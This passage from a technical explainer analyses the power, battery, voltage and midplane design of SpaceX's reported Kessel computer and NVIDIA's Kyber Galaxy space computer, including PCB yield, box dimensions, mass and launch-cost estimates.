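The battery would be fairly light. At an assumed 150 watt-hours per kilogram, 12.5 kWh of storage weighs about 83 kg. Batteries last longer if they never discharge fully, so SpaceX might install twice as much, which would weigh around 170 kg.

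The longest shadows, at twenty minutes, would take about 70 kWh, nearly six times as much as the ten-minute peak. This assumes that the satellite uses 205 kW in total, with 175 kW for the computer and 30 kW for everything else, the margin in the June design. The battery would weigh at least 450 kg, or about twice that if it discharged only halfway. SpaceX could avoid most of this mass by slowing the computer down in the shadow, but it would lose some computing time for three months of the year. That choice would be consistent with Buntz's account, which lists reduced battery requirements among SpaceX's arguments for computing in orbit.

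If the computer keeps running through the shadow, the solar array also has to be larger, because it must recharge the battery during the sunlit part of each orbit. It would need to produce about 260 kW to support a constant 205 kW. This is close to the October figure of more than 250 kW, but SpaceX may have chosen that size for another reason, such as to allow for ageing cells or to run near peak power for hours without draining the battery.

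A battery doesn't help with the heat from these peaks. Ten minutes at 75 kW above average releases 45 megajoules, enough to warm a tonne of water by 11 degrees. Unless the satellite carries a great deal of coolant to store that heat, the radiators would have to shed most of it as it arrives, and would run hotter than they do at 175 kW. GeekRadar notes that a satellite with enough electricity for a heavy job may still have to run it more slowly because it can't get rid of the heat.

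### Voltage and current inside the box

The package has more influence on how power reaches the chips. Even without the ground rack's power shelves, the computer needs converters between the satellite's main power line and the boards. The size of those converters depends partly on the voltages SpaceX chooses.

Current is power divided by voltage, so delivering 250 kW takes 5,000 amperes at 50 volts but only about 310 at 800 volts. Because losses grow with the square of the current, the same piece of copper would lose 256 times as much power at the lower voltage. To keep the loss equal, the 50-volt conductor would need 256 times the cross-section and mass.

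This matters most in the long connections from the solar wings, whose tips are more than 35 metres from the middle of the satellite. Carrying the power that far at 50 volts would take an impractical amount of copper. But high voltage can cause arcs between exposed conductors in low orbit, because the thin gas around the satellite is electrically charged. The International Space Station's arrays run at about 160 volts. SpaceX would need good insulation to use a much higher voltage on the wings, or it could collect the power at a moderate voltage and raise the voltage inside the satellite.

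The reports on the July and August changes do not give the computer's voltage, so 50 and 800 volts are only examples here. On 4 August Musk said that SpaceX would also use the satellite's design in its own data centres, without the solar panels and radiators, according to Basenor's *Starmind V1 in Data Centers* (2026). This is at most a hint of an 800-volt input, which would suit newer data centres that distribute direct current at that voltage and which SpaceX could also use in orbit. If Kessel keeps the electrical design of NVIDIA's boards, each module would still need about 50 volts, so some part of the box would have to carry very large currents.

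A shorter box can carry those currents through shorter conductors, which weigh less and lose less power. For example, two copper bars, one for each direction, could each have a cross-section of 20 cm² and carry 5,000 amperes along their full length. At 2 metres, about the height of a 48U rack, they would together weigh 72 kg and lose 850 watts. At 40 centimetres, the height of 9U, they would weigh 14 kg and lose 170 watts. The real savings would be smaller, since modules along the way draw off current and designers can make the bars thinner towards the end. Even the full 680 watts is less than 0.3% of the peak power, so the 58 kg of copper would be the more useful saving on a satellite.

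## August to November 2026: Kessel replaces the rack's cables with a circuit board

In August 2026 SpaceX and NVIDIA began to describe the satellite's computer. On an earnings call on 4 August, Musk said the Starmind satellite would be "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer" and that launches would start in 2027, according to the transcript from SpaceX (2026). He expected to use the same design on the ground, because it would be "a radical simplification of the normal NVL72 rack" and would cost less. He also called the NVL72 a much better design than "a standard rack-style design", presumably meaning the optimised version, since the ordinary NVL72 is a rack.

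The joint announcement came on 24 August, when NVIDIA said it was working with SpaceX's AI division to adapt the NVL72 to orbit while keeping the architecture and software it shares with ground systems. Musk wrote the same day that the launches would reach "significant scale in 2028". NVIDIA's release gave no dimensions or mass to support his description of the machine as denser and lighter than a traditional rack. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* (2026) listed the problems an orbital version faces, including radiation and launch vibration. The companies had not yet explained how they would make the machine denser.

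### What SemiAnalysis reported on 11 November

A possible explanation came on 11 November, when SemiAnalysis described Kessel in a post on X. *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the post in detail. Kessel keeps the 72 GPU packages, 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays of NVIDIA's current Oberon rack design, but drops the cartridges that hold the NVLink cables. Instead, the trays plug into both sides of a circuit board in the middle of the rack, so they stand back to back.

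This board, the midplane, has 84 layers and uses an insulating material called M10. It is passive, meaning it holds wiring and connectors but no chips to amplify a fading signal. It links all 27 trays, whereas the small midplanes in the standard compute trays each link only the parts within one tray.

SemiAnalysis described Kessel as a "mini Kyber", after a larger rack that NVIDIA is developing for a later GPU generation. Kyber also uses a midplane but has twice as many GPU packages. SpaceX intends Kessel for both data centres and satellites, like the machine Musk described in August. The two may well be the same project, then, but the coverage of the post doesn't establish that.

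The post is also the only source for these details. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* and the other news reports repeat it, so they are not independent confirmation.

### How a signal travels over the cables

In the standard rack, a signal from a GPU to a switch chip takes four steps:

1. It leaves the GPU through the base of its package and enters the circuit board underneath.
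2. A trace, which is a thin strip of copper inside the board, carries it to a connector at the back of the compute tray.
3. The connector passes it to a cable cartridge, where a pair of wires carries it up or down the rack.
4. Another connector passes it into a switch tray, where a trace leads to the switch chip.

The switch chip then sends the data to the receiving GPU by the same kind of route in reverse.

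The rack has slightly more than 5,000 cables for 72 GPUs, so each GPU has about 72 wire pairs, or two for each of the 36 switch chips. NVLink's 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU counts both directions, so each GPU sends 1.8 terabytes, or 14,400 gigabits, per second. Each of its 72 pairs therefore carries 200 gigabits per second out of the GPU and another 200 in.

The longest cables run from the top compute tray to the lowest switch tray, 18 positions below. At 44.45 mm per position, the vertical distance is 800 mm, and the horizontal sections at both ends bring the total length close to a metre.

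### How it travels over the midplane

In Kessel the signal would still cross the boards inside the two trays. The third step differs because the compute tray's connector plugs directly into the midplane. The signal enters a via, a hole with copper-plated walls that runs through the board's layers. It leaves the via at one layer, follows a trace to the position of the correct switch tray, and goes through another via to a connector on the midplane's opposite face.

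The length of that trace depends on how the trays are oriented. If the compute trays were upright and the switch trays lay flat, each compute tray would cross each switch tray once. The 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays would cross at 162 points, and 32 wire pairs could pass almost straight through the board at each point. Lockwood, who photographed NVIDIA's Kyber hardware at GTC conferences, notes that the Cray EX supercomputer places its blades at right angles and so needs no midplane.

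Kyber's compute and switch trays are both upright, so its midplane has to move many signals sideways. Kessel probably does something similar, because a board that only passed signals from front to back wouldn't need 84 layers.

### Why the trays can sit closer together

A bundle of more than 5,000 cables needs a channel behind the trays, and bending the cables sharply damages the signal. All the trays also have to face the same channel, so the standard rack stacks them in a single column.

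A midplane has connectors on both faces, so the switch trays can move from the middle of the column to the other side of the board. If the trays kept their present height, the stack would shrink from 27U to 18U. The compute trays above and below the old switch section would also move together, shortening the longest connections.

Midplanes have been common in blade servers for years, but they usually needed openings for cooling air, as ServeTheHome explains in its coverage of the Kyber prototype. A fully liquid-cooled machine doesn't need those openings, so its designers can use the space for connectors and wiring.

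The drawback is that a signal fades faster in a board than in a good cable of the same length, because the board's traces are thinner than the cable's wire and the insulation around them usually absorbs more energy. SpaceX therefore can't simply put a board behind a full-height rack. The midplane allows the trays to be close together, but it also requires them to be close in order to work.

A technician can repair a cable fault by replacing one of the four cartridges, but a midplane fault is in a part that every tray depends on. Lockwood counted 72 connector housings with 152 pins each on the compute side of the 2025 Kyber prototype, almost 11,000 pins in total, and worried about bending them. Kessel would need a similar number, because 5,000 wire pairs mean more than 10,000 signal contacts on each face. The pins would mainly be at risk of bending in the factory and in data centres, since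 nobody inserts trays in orbit.

### Signal loss and the M10 laminate

A circuit board consists of copper layers separated by laminate, an insulator usually made of glass fibre and resin. Designers place solid copper layers between the signal layers to keep neighbouring signals from interfering with each other. If half of Kessel's 84 layers are solid copper, the other 42 have to carry about 5,000 wire pairs, or roughly 120 each.

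At 200 gigabits per second, a signal that encodes two bits at a time changes 100 billion times a second. The electronics then have to handle frequencies of up to about 50 gigahertz. At such frequencies the laminate's molecules absorb part of the signal's energy and turn it into heat. The following formula gives this loss in decibels per metre:

loss = 8.69 × π × f × √ε × tan δ ÷ c

Here f is the frequency in hertz and c is the speed of light in metres per second. The permittivity, ε, determines how much the material slows the signal, and the loss tangent, tan δ, measures how readily the material absorbs the signal's energy. A loss of 3 decibels halves the signal's power, and a loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of it.

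A 50-gigahertz signal travelling along a 50 cm trace in ordinary circuit-board material, with a permittivity of 4.2 and a loss tangent of 0.02, would lose about 93 decibels, leaving less than a billionth of its power. With a permittivity of 3.2 and a loss tangent of 0.002, the loss would fall to 8 decibels, and about 15% of the power would arrive. Halving that loss tangent to 0.001 would raise the share to about 39%. These are round numbers for illustration, not the properties of a particular product.

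M10 is meant to reduce this loss. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 describes it as an ultra-low-loss laminate and says that Kyber uses the lower grade M9 (*绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架*, 2026). Kessel's board may need the better material because it has fewer layers. That leaves less room for wiring, so designers have to make the traces narrower or send them on longer routes, and both increase the loss.

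The copper's surface also matters, because at 50 gigahertz nearly all the current flows within about 0.3 micrometres of it. On rough foil the current has to follow the bumps, which adds resistance. *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports growing demand for smooth copper foil for this reason. But smooth foil doesn't grip the laminate as well, so manufacturers have to find other ways to keep it attached.

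### Drilling and alignment

The factory etches the wiring onto thin sheets, presses the sheets together under heat and then drills the holes for the vias. If each layer and its insulation were 0.1 mm thick, an 84-layer board would be about 8 mm thick, and a hole 0.25 mm wide would be more than 30 times as deep as it is wide. The drill can wander, and the plating solution has to coat the whole wall evenly. The dense laminates in such boards also wear tools down quickly. Stokel-Walker reports that drill bits are wearing out ten times faster than normal.

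Even well-drilled vias degrade signals. When a signal leaves a via halfway down, part of its energy continues into the unused end, reflects and returns. If the unused end is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection cancels the signal almost completely. That length is only 0.84 mm at 50 gigahertz in a laminate with a permittivity of 3.2. The factory therefore has to drill out the unused copper from the back, stopping just short of the layer where the signal leaves.

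Each hole also has to meet its trace on the correct layer, but the sheets shrink and stretch slightly in the press, by different amounts. If two sheets 500 mm wide are lined up along one edge and one shrinks by 0.01% more than the other, their far edges end up 50 micrometres out of line. The traces on Kyber's midplane are 25 micrometres apart or less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026).

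The same article gives a 5% tolerance for impedance on Kyber's board. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, and it depends on the trace's width and its distance from the surrounding copper. Where impedance changes by 5%, about 2.4% of the signal's voltage reflects. Even a reflection this small matters because NVLink sends data in both directions over the same wires at once. The receiver has to separate the reflection from an incoming signal that is much weaker than the outgoing one.

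### One bad layer spoils the board

The factory can't remove a faulty layer once the layers are pressed together. The Russian technology site ServerNews warns in *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026) that a defect in a single layer can make the whole board useless. It says high-end server motherboards usually have only 15 to 20 layers.

A simple model illustrates the effect. If each layer has the same chance p of being free of faults, and faults occur independently, the chance that all n layers are good is:

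yield = pⁿ

The percentages for p in the table are assumptions, not data from a manufacturer.

| Chance that a layer is good | 20 layers | 84 layers | 156 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 18% | 4% |
| 99% | 82% | 43% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% | 86% |

At a yield of 99% per layer, the factory would have to start 2.3 boards to get one good 84-layer board, and 4.8 to get one good 156-layer board. At 99.9%, the number of layers makes much less difference. The benefit of Kessel's simpler board is therefore much greater if the factory's yield per layer is closer to 99% than to 99.9%.

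A larger layer also has more places for a fault to occur. Kyber's midplane is close to a square metre. If a layer of that size has a 99% chance of being good, a layer with a quarter of the area would have a 99.75% chance. The yield for a board with 84 layers would then be 81% at the smaller size, compared with 43% at the larger. Kessel's midplane may well gain more from being smaller than from having fewer layers.

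Real factories can also do better than the model suggests by testing the layers before pressing them together. Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe Kyber's board as three sections of 26 layers each, joined at the end. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 77% of the sections will be good. A factory that discards bad sections before joining them uses about 101 layers of material for each finished 78-layer board, compared with about 171 if it finds the faults only at the end. But the final pressing and drilling can still ruin a board after the most expensive work has been done.

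### Kyber's reported delay

SemiAnalysis had already reported on 5 July 2026 that NVIDIA's Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, from 2027 to 2028, because a similar midplane was so difficult to manufacture. NVIDIA's chief executive had shown that midplane on stage only in March.

NVIDIA denied the delay, telling Tom's Hardware on 6 July that "our roadmap is intact", but didn't answer follow-up questions. Tom's Hardware noted that NVIDIA might have meant a roadmap it had already revised. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) also reported the denial. The statement doesn't address the midplane, so it is weak evidence against the reported manufacturing problems.

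NVIDIA had good reason to attempt such a board, since a cabled Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables, four times as many as the NVL72, whose cable bundle had already caused trouble. NVIDIA also had a stopgap that joined two Oberon racks back to back, but according to SemiAnalysis it dropped it after its largest customers objected to running two linked cabinets as one machine. Kessel puts its trays back to back within one machine, so it wouldn't raise that objection.

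The current Vera Rubin NVL72 still uses cables and wasn't part of the reported delay. SpaceX could therefore use NVIDIA's ordinary rack in its data centres if Kessel's midplane fails, but a satellite designed around the smaller package would have no easy substitute.

On 1 December NVIDIA used the Kyber name again for Kyber Galaxy, the space computer that Dent (2026) described in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*.

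### Why Kyber's board has 78 layers in some reports and 156 in others

The July reports and Stokel-Walker's article of 27 November give 78 layers, while the coverage of SemiAnalysis's Kessel post gives 156, twice as many. The higher number is most likely the total for two 78-layer stacks, perhaps joined into a single thick board. Lockwood saw two midplanes in each 2026 Kyber rack, so someone may instead have added the layers of two separate boards. The design may also have changed, since IT之家 attributes the 156 layers to an earlier plan for Kyber.

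The difference affects how much easier Kessel's board would be to make. Its 84 layers would be 46% fewer than 156, and 财联社 expects a considerable improvement in yield. But if the comparison is with a single 78-layer board, Kessel's would have six more layers, and any advantage would have to come from its smaller area and better laminate. SemiAnalysis said that fewer layers made production more feasible, but that it was not yet clear whether the smaller version would make a midplane practical.

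Reports also differ on how many GPUs Kyber has. 财联社 gives 576 and IT之家 gives 144. Both can be right if 576 is the number of chips, with four in each of 144 packages, as NVIDIA originally planned for the Rubin Ultra GPU. NVIDIA has since cut that GPU to two chips per package, according to Tom's Hardware.

### SpaceX would buy the chips and choose the rest

NVIDIA normally supplies L6 boards, which come with the GPUs and CPUs already mounted. For Kessel, SpaceX plans to buy the packaged chips from NVIDIA and get the boards elsewhere. 财联社 lists GPUs, CPUs, switches and networking components among the parts that would still come from NVIDIA.

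That leaves many parts for SpaceX to choose. The standard rack's parts include circuit boards, connectors, cold plates, coolant couplings, busbars and the chassis, according to SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA now decides which suppliers qualify for much of this hardware. Under the new plan SpaceX would keep its own list of suppliers, according to 金融界's *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. It could bargain with suppliers directly, avoid paying an intermediary and choose parts that suit a satellite, such as connectors that withstand launch vibration.

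SpaceX buys enough hardware to justify designing the boards. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company expects about 13 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, with 3.6 gigawatts already under construction. Morgan Stanley expects a little over 8 gigawatts by the end of that year, according to 金融界. Even one gigawatt would power about 4,500 systems at 220 kW each. SpaceX could spread the design cost over all of them, which would be much harder with satellites alone.

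It is less clear whether Kessel would be cheaper, as Musk said of the August design. The savings on cables and purchasing would have to exceed the cost of the midplane, and ServerNews doubts that replacing the cables with a board will alone reduce manufacturing costs. M10 almost certainly costs more than M9, and a low yield would raise the price further. At a yield of 43%, the manufacturer pays to make about 2.3 boards for every good one.

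SpaceX would also take on the integration risk, the risk that parts that work separately fail to work together. In the standard rack, NVIDIA designs the path from GPU to switch and tests it as one system. If a link in Kessel produced errors, SpaceX's engineers would have to determine whether the cause was a chip, a tray's board, a connector or the midplane, and suppliers might blame one another. For a satellite, the engineers would have to find the cause before launch.

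The schedule leaves little time to fix such problems. The first launch is planned for the fourth quarter of 2027, which begins less than eleven months after SemiAnalysis's report. A delay as long as the one SemiAnalysis reported for Kyber would move that launch to late 2028 or later.

NVIDIA would sell the same number of chips for each system but lose the sale of the boards and some influence over their suppliers. Other large customers might follow SpaceX's example. ServerNews suggests this could still help NVIDIA, because cloud companies that can build their own systems around its chips have less reason to develop chips themselves.

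SpaceX would still depend on NVIDIA for the most important parts, so having a choice of board makers wouldn't help if the GPUs arrived late. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Is Going Exclusive With Nvidia for AI Compute* (2026) warned in August that relying on a single chip supplier exposes the company to production delays.

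## November 2026: what a height of 9U means

The evidence for the 9U figure is weaker than for the other details of Kessel. The figure appears alongside a height of 40 cm and a "horizontal" layout, and no first-hand source has turned up for any of the three. IT之家 and 财联社 both describe SemiAnalysis's post of 11 November at length, including the back-to-back trays, but neither gives a height or the trays' orientation, so the attribution of these details to SemiAnalysis is unconfirmed. The 40 cm figure adds no support because it is just 9U converted to centimetres.

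The 9U figure may come from a picture, from research that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, or from someone's estimate. It could also be a mix-up, since Kessel has nine switch trays and nine 1U trays stacked together would be 9U high. Arithmetic can't confirm the figure, but it can show whether a 72-GPU computer would fit in a box that low, and how wide and deep the box would have to be.

### Two ways to fit 27 trays into 40 centimetres

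Even with the switch trays on the other side of the midplane, a single column of compute trays would be 18U (800 mm) tall, twice the height available in a 9U box.

The word "horizontal" could describe two arrangements. The trays could lie flat, as they do now, in two columns of nine, or stand on edge in a horizontal row, like the modules in NVIDIA's larger Kyber rack, which NVIDIA has compared to books on a shelf. Both are inferences, and no published drawing or photograph of Kessel shows which is correct.

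The dimensions below assume a tray is 440 mm wide and 800 mm deep. The width is typical of 19-inch equipment, which NVIDIA's rack accepts, according to slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference. The depth is a guess that leaves about 270 mm of the basic frame for the cables, busbar and manifolds behind the trays.

With flat trays, the height is exactly 9U. Two columns of compute trays, with a little room for guides, make the box about 900 mm wide. The depth is 800 mm for the compute trays, perhaps 50 mm for the midplane and its connectors, and another 800 mm for the switch trays.

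With the trays on edge, their width becomes the height of the box. NVIDIA's present trays are 440 mm wide and would need 9.9U, so SpaceX would have to make them about a tenth narrower. It could do this because it plans to buy its own boards, but a tray with the same area would then be 880 mm deep. Eighteen trays side by side take up 800 mm.

| | Flat, in two columns | On edge, in a row |
|---|---|---|
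| Height | 400 mm | 400 mm (440 mm with present trays) |
| Width | 900 mm | 800 mm |
| Depth | 1,650 mm | 1,810 mm |
| Volume | 594 litres | 579 litres |
| Longest sideways and vertical route across the midplane | about 0.58 m | about 0.73 m |

The volumes are almost the same because both boxes hold the same trays. Both also have empty space because nine switch trays fill only half the area behind the eighteen compute trays. SpaceX could put power converters in the gap or redesign the switch trays to fill it. In the flat layout, switch trays twice as wide and half as deep would reduce the box's depth to 1,250 mm and its volume to 450 litres.

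The last row of the table assumes connectors in the middle of each tray, with the switch trays centred behind the flat columns or spread out behind the upright row. Route length matters because signals fade quickly in a circuit board. In a laminate with a permittivity of 3.2 and a loss tangent of 0.002, about 11% of a 50-gigahertz signal's power would remain after the 0.58 m route and 6% after the 0.73 m one. Flat trays therefore have an advantage, although better connector positions could shorten either route.

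Kyber's design makes it more likely that Kessel's trays stand on edge. According to Lockwood, each rack in the version of Kyber shown in 2026 has two chassis with 18 upright compute modules apiece, and each module has sockets for four GPUs and two CPUs. One chassis therefore holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the same as Kessel. The 2025 prototype had four chassis stacked in one rack. If that rack was 48U tall, each chassis was at most 12U tall, so upright modules are realistic in a box of about this height.

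The switches are less similar. Lockwood describes a large switch module in the 2026 Kyber that spans both chassis and their midplanes, whereas Kessel reportedly keeps nine separate switch trays, as in the current rack. SpaceX might combine the two arrangements, with upright compute trays in front of the midplane and nine flat switch trays behind it. This would also be 9U tall, but trays at right angles to each other are unlikely because the midplane has 84 layers.

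The midplane would measure about 0.36 m² with flat trays and 0.32 m² with upright ones, which is too close to help decide between the layouts. Both are roughly a third of the area of Kyber's board. The earlier yield example assumed a quarter of Kyber's area. At a third, the yield of its 84-layer board would be about 75% instead of 81%.

Neither box would fit in an ordinary rack, which is 600 mm wide on the outside. To stand 18 trays side by side within that width, SpaceX would have to make each less than 33 mm thick, down from 44 mm. Two columns of flat trays would need trays less than 300 mm wide. SpaceX reportedly wants to use Kessel on the ground as well, so it would need either much smaller trays or a wider rack of its own.

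### Where the other 39U go

A 9U box is 39U shorter than the standard rack. The following breakdown of that difference assumes flat trays in two columns and, as before, 2U for management switches.

| Part | Height in the standard rack | Possible change in a 9U box | Height saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shelves | 12U | Equipment outside the box supplies direct current | 12U |
| Remaining space | 7U | Omitted | 7U |
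| Management switches | 2U | Smaller, and placed behind the midplane or outside the box | 2U |
| NVLink switch trays | 9U | Moved to the other side of the midplane | 9U |
| Compute trays | 18U | Two columns instead of one | 9U |
| **Total** | **48U** | | **39U** |

Removing the items in the first three rows from the box accounts for only 21U of this reduction. The other 18U comes from using width and depth instead of height. If the trays stand on edge, the same 21U is removed, but the stack of 27 remaining trays runs horizontally.

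The power shelves are the largest item, and NVIDIA is already planning to move them out of its ground racks. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* reports that Kyber puts fans and power supplies outside the rack to make room for more computing. Lockwood saw a separate power cabinet, meant to stand beside the rack, with seven 3U shelves of 110 kW each and five battery units. The batteries mainly protect upstream electrical equipment from rapid power swings during training.

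A satellite still needs converters, and they also take up space. If they sit next to the computer, leaving them out of the 9U box doesn't save that space.

Removing the cable cartridges saves depth but none of the 39U of height. The busbar and coolant manifolds also stand behind the trays, but they are harder to remove because the trays still need power and liquid. The midplane now sits where those connections used to be, so the designers have to route the pipes around it, through openings in it, or to the outer ends of the trays.

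Access for technicians takes up no rack units either, but it does take up floor space. Someone pulling out an 800 mm tray needs at least 800 mm of free space in front of the rack. If there are trays on both sides of a midplane, a data centre needs clearance at the back as well. A satellite doesn't need this clearance after launch.

SpaceX could also shorten the compute trays, whose front half holds no GPUs or CPUs. The eight fast network adapters there connect a tray to neighbouring racks, so they are less useful in a satellite that runs one 72-GPU computer. If SpaceX removed or moved enough of the equipment in the front half to halve the depth of the compute trays, and also used the shallower switch trays, the flat box would measure about 850 mm from front to back.

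### A third of the volume

NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, its own 72-GPU space computer, three weeks after the Kessel post. NVIDIA (2026) describes the design as dense and compact. Most coverage repeats that it is one-third the size of the ground rack, and AiSeek's *Kyber Galaxy pairs 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, notes that this figure came without absolute dimensions.

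"Size" here almost certainly means volume. An AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's technical post gives the target as a third of the mass and volume, and GeekRadar attributes the same target to the company. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck said at a briefing that the machine is about three times smaller and lighter than the racks on Earth. The final machine could still be larger than the target.

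At a third of the volume of the standard 48U rack, Kyber Galaxy would be 16U tall if it had the same footprint. To be 9U tall, it would need a footprint 16/9, or about 1.8, times as large. The standard rack measures 600 by 1,200 mm and covers 0.72 m², so Kyber Galaxy would cover about 1.28 m². It might measure 900 by 1,420 mm or 800 by 1,600 mm.

Those measurements are close to the layouts with unchanged trays. The flat version would have to lose 230 mm of its 1,650 mm depth, and the upright one 210 mm of its 1,810 mm. Reshaping the switch trays would save more than that. A machine could therefore be 9U high and take up a third of the volume without smaller compute trays.

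GeekRadar reports that Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades on a midplane, the same numbers as Kessel. The two may still be different boxes, because any designer who starts with the NVL72's trays and replaces its cables with a midplane will probably end up with something similar. The word "blades" could mean that the modules stand upright, as in Kyber, though manufacturers also use it for flat modules.

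A 9U box with the footprint of the ground rack couldn't hold the present trays. Its volume would be only 288 litres, whereas 27 trays of the assumed size occupy 422 litres. To build Kessel as a standard rack cut down to less than a fifth of its height, SpaceX would first have to shrink the trays by at least 32%.

### How dense the smaller box is

The ground rack's 48U have a volume of 1,536 litres, excluding the structure above and below them. A third of that is 512 litres. Calculating power density also requires the power draw, which is known only for the ground rack. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) puts it at 156–227 kW, and the upper end matches Supermicro's cooling figure. The table assumes that the space version draws the same power as the ground rack.

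| Package | Volume | Power per litre | Volume per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rack, all 48U | 1,536 litres | 0.10–0.15 kW | 21 litres |
| Standard rack, only the 27U of trays | 864 litres | 0.18–0.26 kW | 12 litres |
| One-third of the standard rack | 512 litres | 0.30–0.44 kW | 7 litres |
| 9U with the standard rack's footprint | 288 litres | 0.54–0.79 kW | 4 litres |

At SpaceX's planned average of 175 kW, the one-third package would have a power density of 0.34 kW per litre. Each chip produces the same heat as before, so the cold plates don't have to remove any more of it. The difficulty is fitting the pipes and conductors into much less space while still delivering the same coolant and current.

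Leaving out everything but the trays raises the density by a factor of 1.8, as the second row shows. Packing the remaining parts more closely raises it by a further factor of 1.7, for a total of about three. The second step is harder. The part of the standard rack that holds the trays takes up 864 litres, of which about 442 are frame, rails, cables, busbar, manifolds and empty space. If the trays keep their present volume, a 512-litre box leaves only 90 litres for the midplane, pipes, conductors and case.

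The comparison also somewhat overstates how much smaller the space version is. According to GeekRadar, the one-third targets apply only to the computing package. NVIDIA says on its product page that partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling and communications. The ground rack, however, contains its own power shelves. Without them, its volume would be 1,152 litres, and Kyber Galaxy would be 44% as large.

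According to AiSeek, NVIDIA says that Kyber Galaxy keeps the computing density of the ground system while taking up a third of the space. Both can't be true if density means computing per litre, because the machine fits the same 72 GPUs and the same peak performance into a third of the volume, which triples the density. Computing per kilogram would also triple if NVIDIA meets its target for mass. NVIDIA's description makes sense only if it means that each system has as much computing power as before, with all 72 GPUs still working as one.

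On the ground, a rack of Kessels would reach its power limit before it ran out of height. If SpaceX could make the boxes narrow enough for a rack, five of them, with 360 GPUs in total, would fit in 48U. At 220 kW each, they would draw 1.1 MW, more than four times the 250 kW that NVIDIA's current rack specification allows and nearly twice the 600 kW planned for the first version of Kyber. A single Kessel would use most of the 250 kW, leaving the other 39U largely empty.

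## December 2026: Kyber Galaxy and fitting the computer into a satellite

NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy on 1 December 2026 at its GTC conference in Washington. It has the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as the ground rack but no internal cables, and it takes up about a third of the volume. TechSpot gives its mass as about 0.5 tonnes, which NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck compared to the payload of a typical commercial satellite. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the ground rack at 1.5 tonnes.

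The first launch is planned for 2027, on one of SpaceX's Starmind satellites. In August, Musk had given the fourth quarter as the target. NVIDIA hasn't committed to a delivery date, and its release says features will come on a "when-and-if-available" basis.

SpaceX is the only customer NVIDIA has named so far. The two companies also want to produce a reference architecture, a basic design that other space companies could build on. NVIDIA's product page also mentions an "NVL4-class" version. Judging by the name, it probably has four GPUs, the number in one compute tray, which would suit satellites with much less power than AI1.

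### Is Kyber Galaxy the machine reported as Kessel?

There is no public confirmation that it is, and the matching processors, trays and midplane don't settle the question.

The satellite plans are better evidence that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same computer. NVIDIA had promised an optimised NVL72 for the first Starmind satellite, and Kyber Galaxy will now fly on Starmind. SpaceX reportedly plans to use Kessel in satellites too, and it has little reason to develop two different 72-GPU computers for the same job. SemiAnalysis's description of Kessel as a "mini Kyber" also fits the name NVIDIA chose three weeks later.

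The main evidence against a match is that different companies would control the hardware. SpaceX reportedly plans to buy only packaged chips for Kessel and get the circuit boards elsewhere, whereas Kyber Galaxy is an NVIDIA product that other companies will be able to use. Kessel is also meant for data centres on the ground, while NVIDIA presents Kyber Galaxy only as a computer for orbit.

Both accounts could be true if the machines share a design. SpaceX might build its own version for its data centres and satellites, while NVIDIA offers a space version to everyone else. Musk's statements are consistent with this. In August he wrote of "our design", made in partnership with NVIDIA, and in December he spoke of "codesigning Kyber Galaxy with NVIDIA". The machines therefore seem likely to have a common origin, but we can't tell how much they share without a layer count for Kyber Galaxy's midplane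 or the names of its board suppliers.

### What the half tonne includes

TechSpot questions whether the 0.5 tonnes includes the radiators, the solar arrays and the rest of the satellite. NVIDIA leaves all of these to partners, so the figure probably covers only the computer. The radiators alone would probably exceed it, since estimates of their mass for AI1's June design already ranged from 550 to 1,100 kg. It is unclear whether NVIDIA counted the pumps, the coolant or the converters that step down the satellite's voltage.

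Leaving out equipment that a satellite doesn't need can account for only part of the weight reduction. Vertiv's empty rack frame weighs 180 kg. Assuming each of the four power shelves weighs 60 kg, removing them and the frame saves 420 kg. The remaining 580 kg has to come from the cables, busbar, pipes and trays. Even if the midplane and case weighed nothing, the 27 trays in a 500 kg machine could average at most 18.5 kg each.

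The mass saving is large relative to the satellite. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, a satellite with a peak power of 250 kW would weigh about 3.6 tons, assuming the ratio still holds for the more powerful design. The computer would make up about 14% of that. With a 1.5-tonne computer instead, the satellite would weigh about 4.6 tons, or 28% more.

### What it costs to launch a tonne

The savings depend on the launch price, which Forethought expects to fall steeply if SpaceX can reuse both stages of its Starship rocket. The study assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a 220 kW computer would cost about $5.6 million, though NVIDIA hasn't published a price for Kyber Galaxy and a space version may cost more.

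| Launch price per kg | Forethought's basis for the price | Cost of launching one tonne | Share of the computer's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Early 2026 | $1.5 million | 27% |
| $475 | Starship, used once | $475,000 | 8% |
| $228 | Booster flies ten times, upper stage once | $228,000 | 4% |
| $93 | Both stages fly ten times | $93,000 | 1.7% |
| $51 | Both stages fly 25 times | $51,000 | 0.9% |
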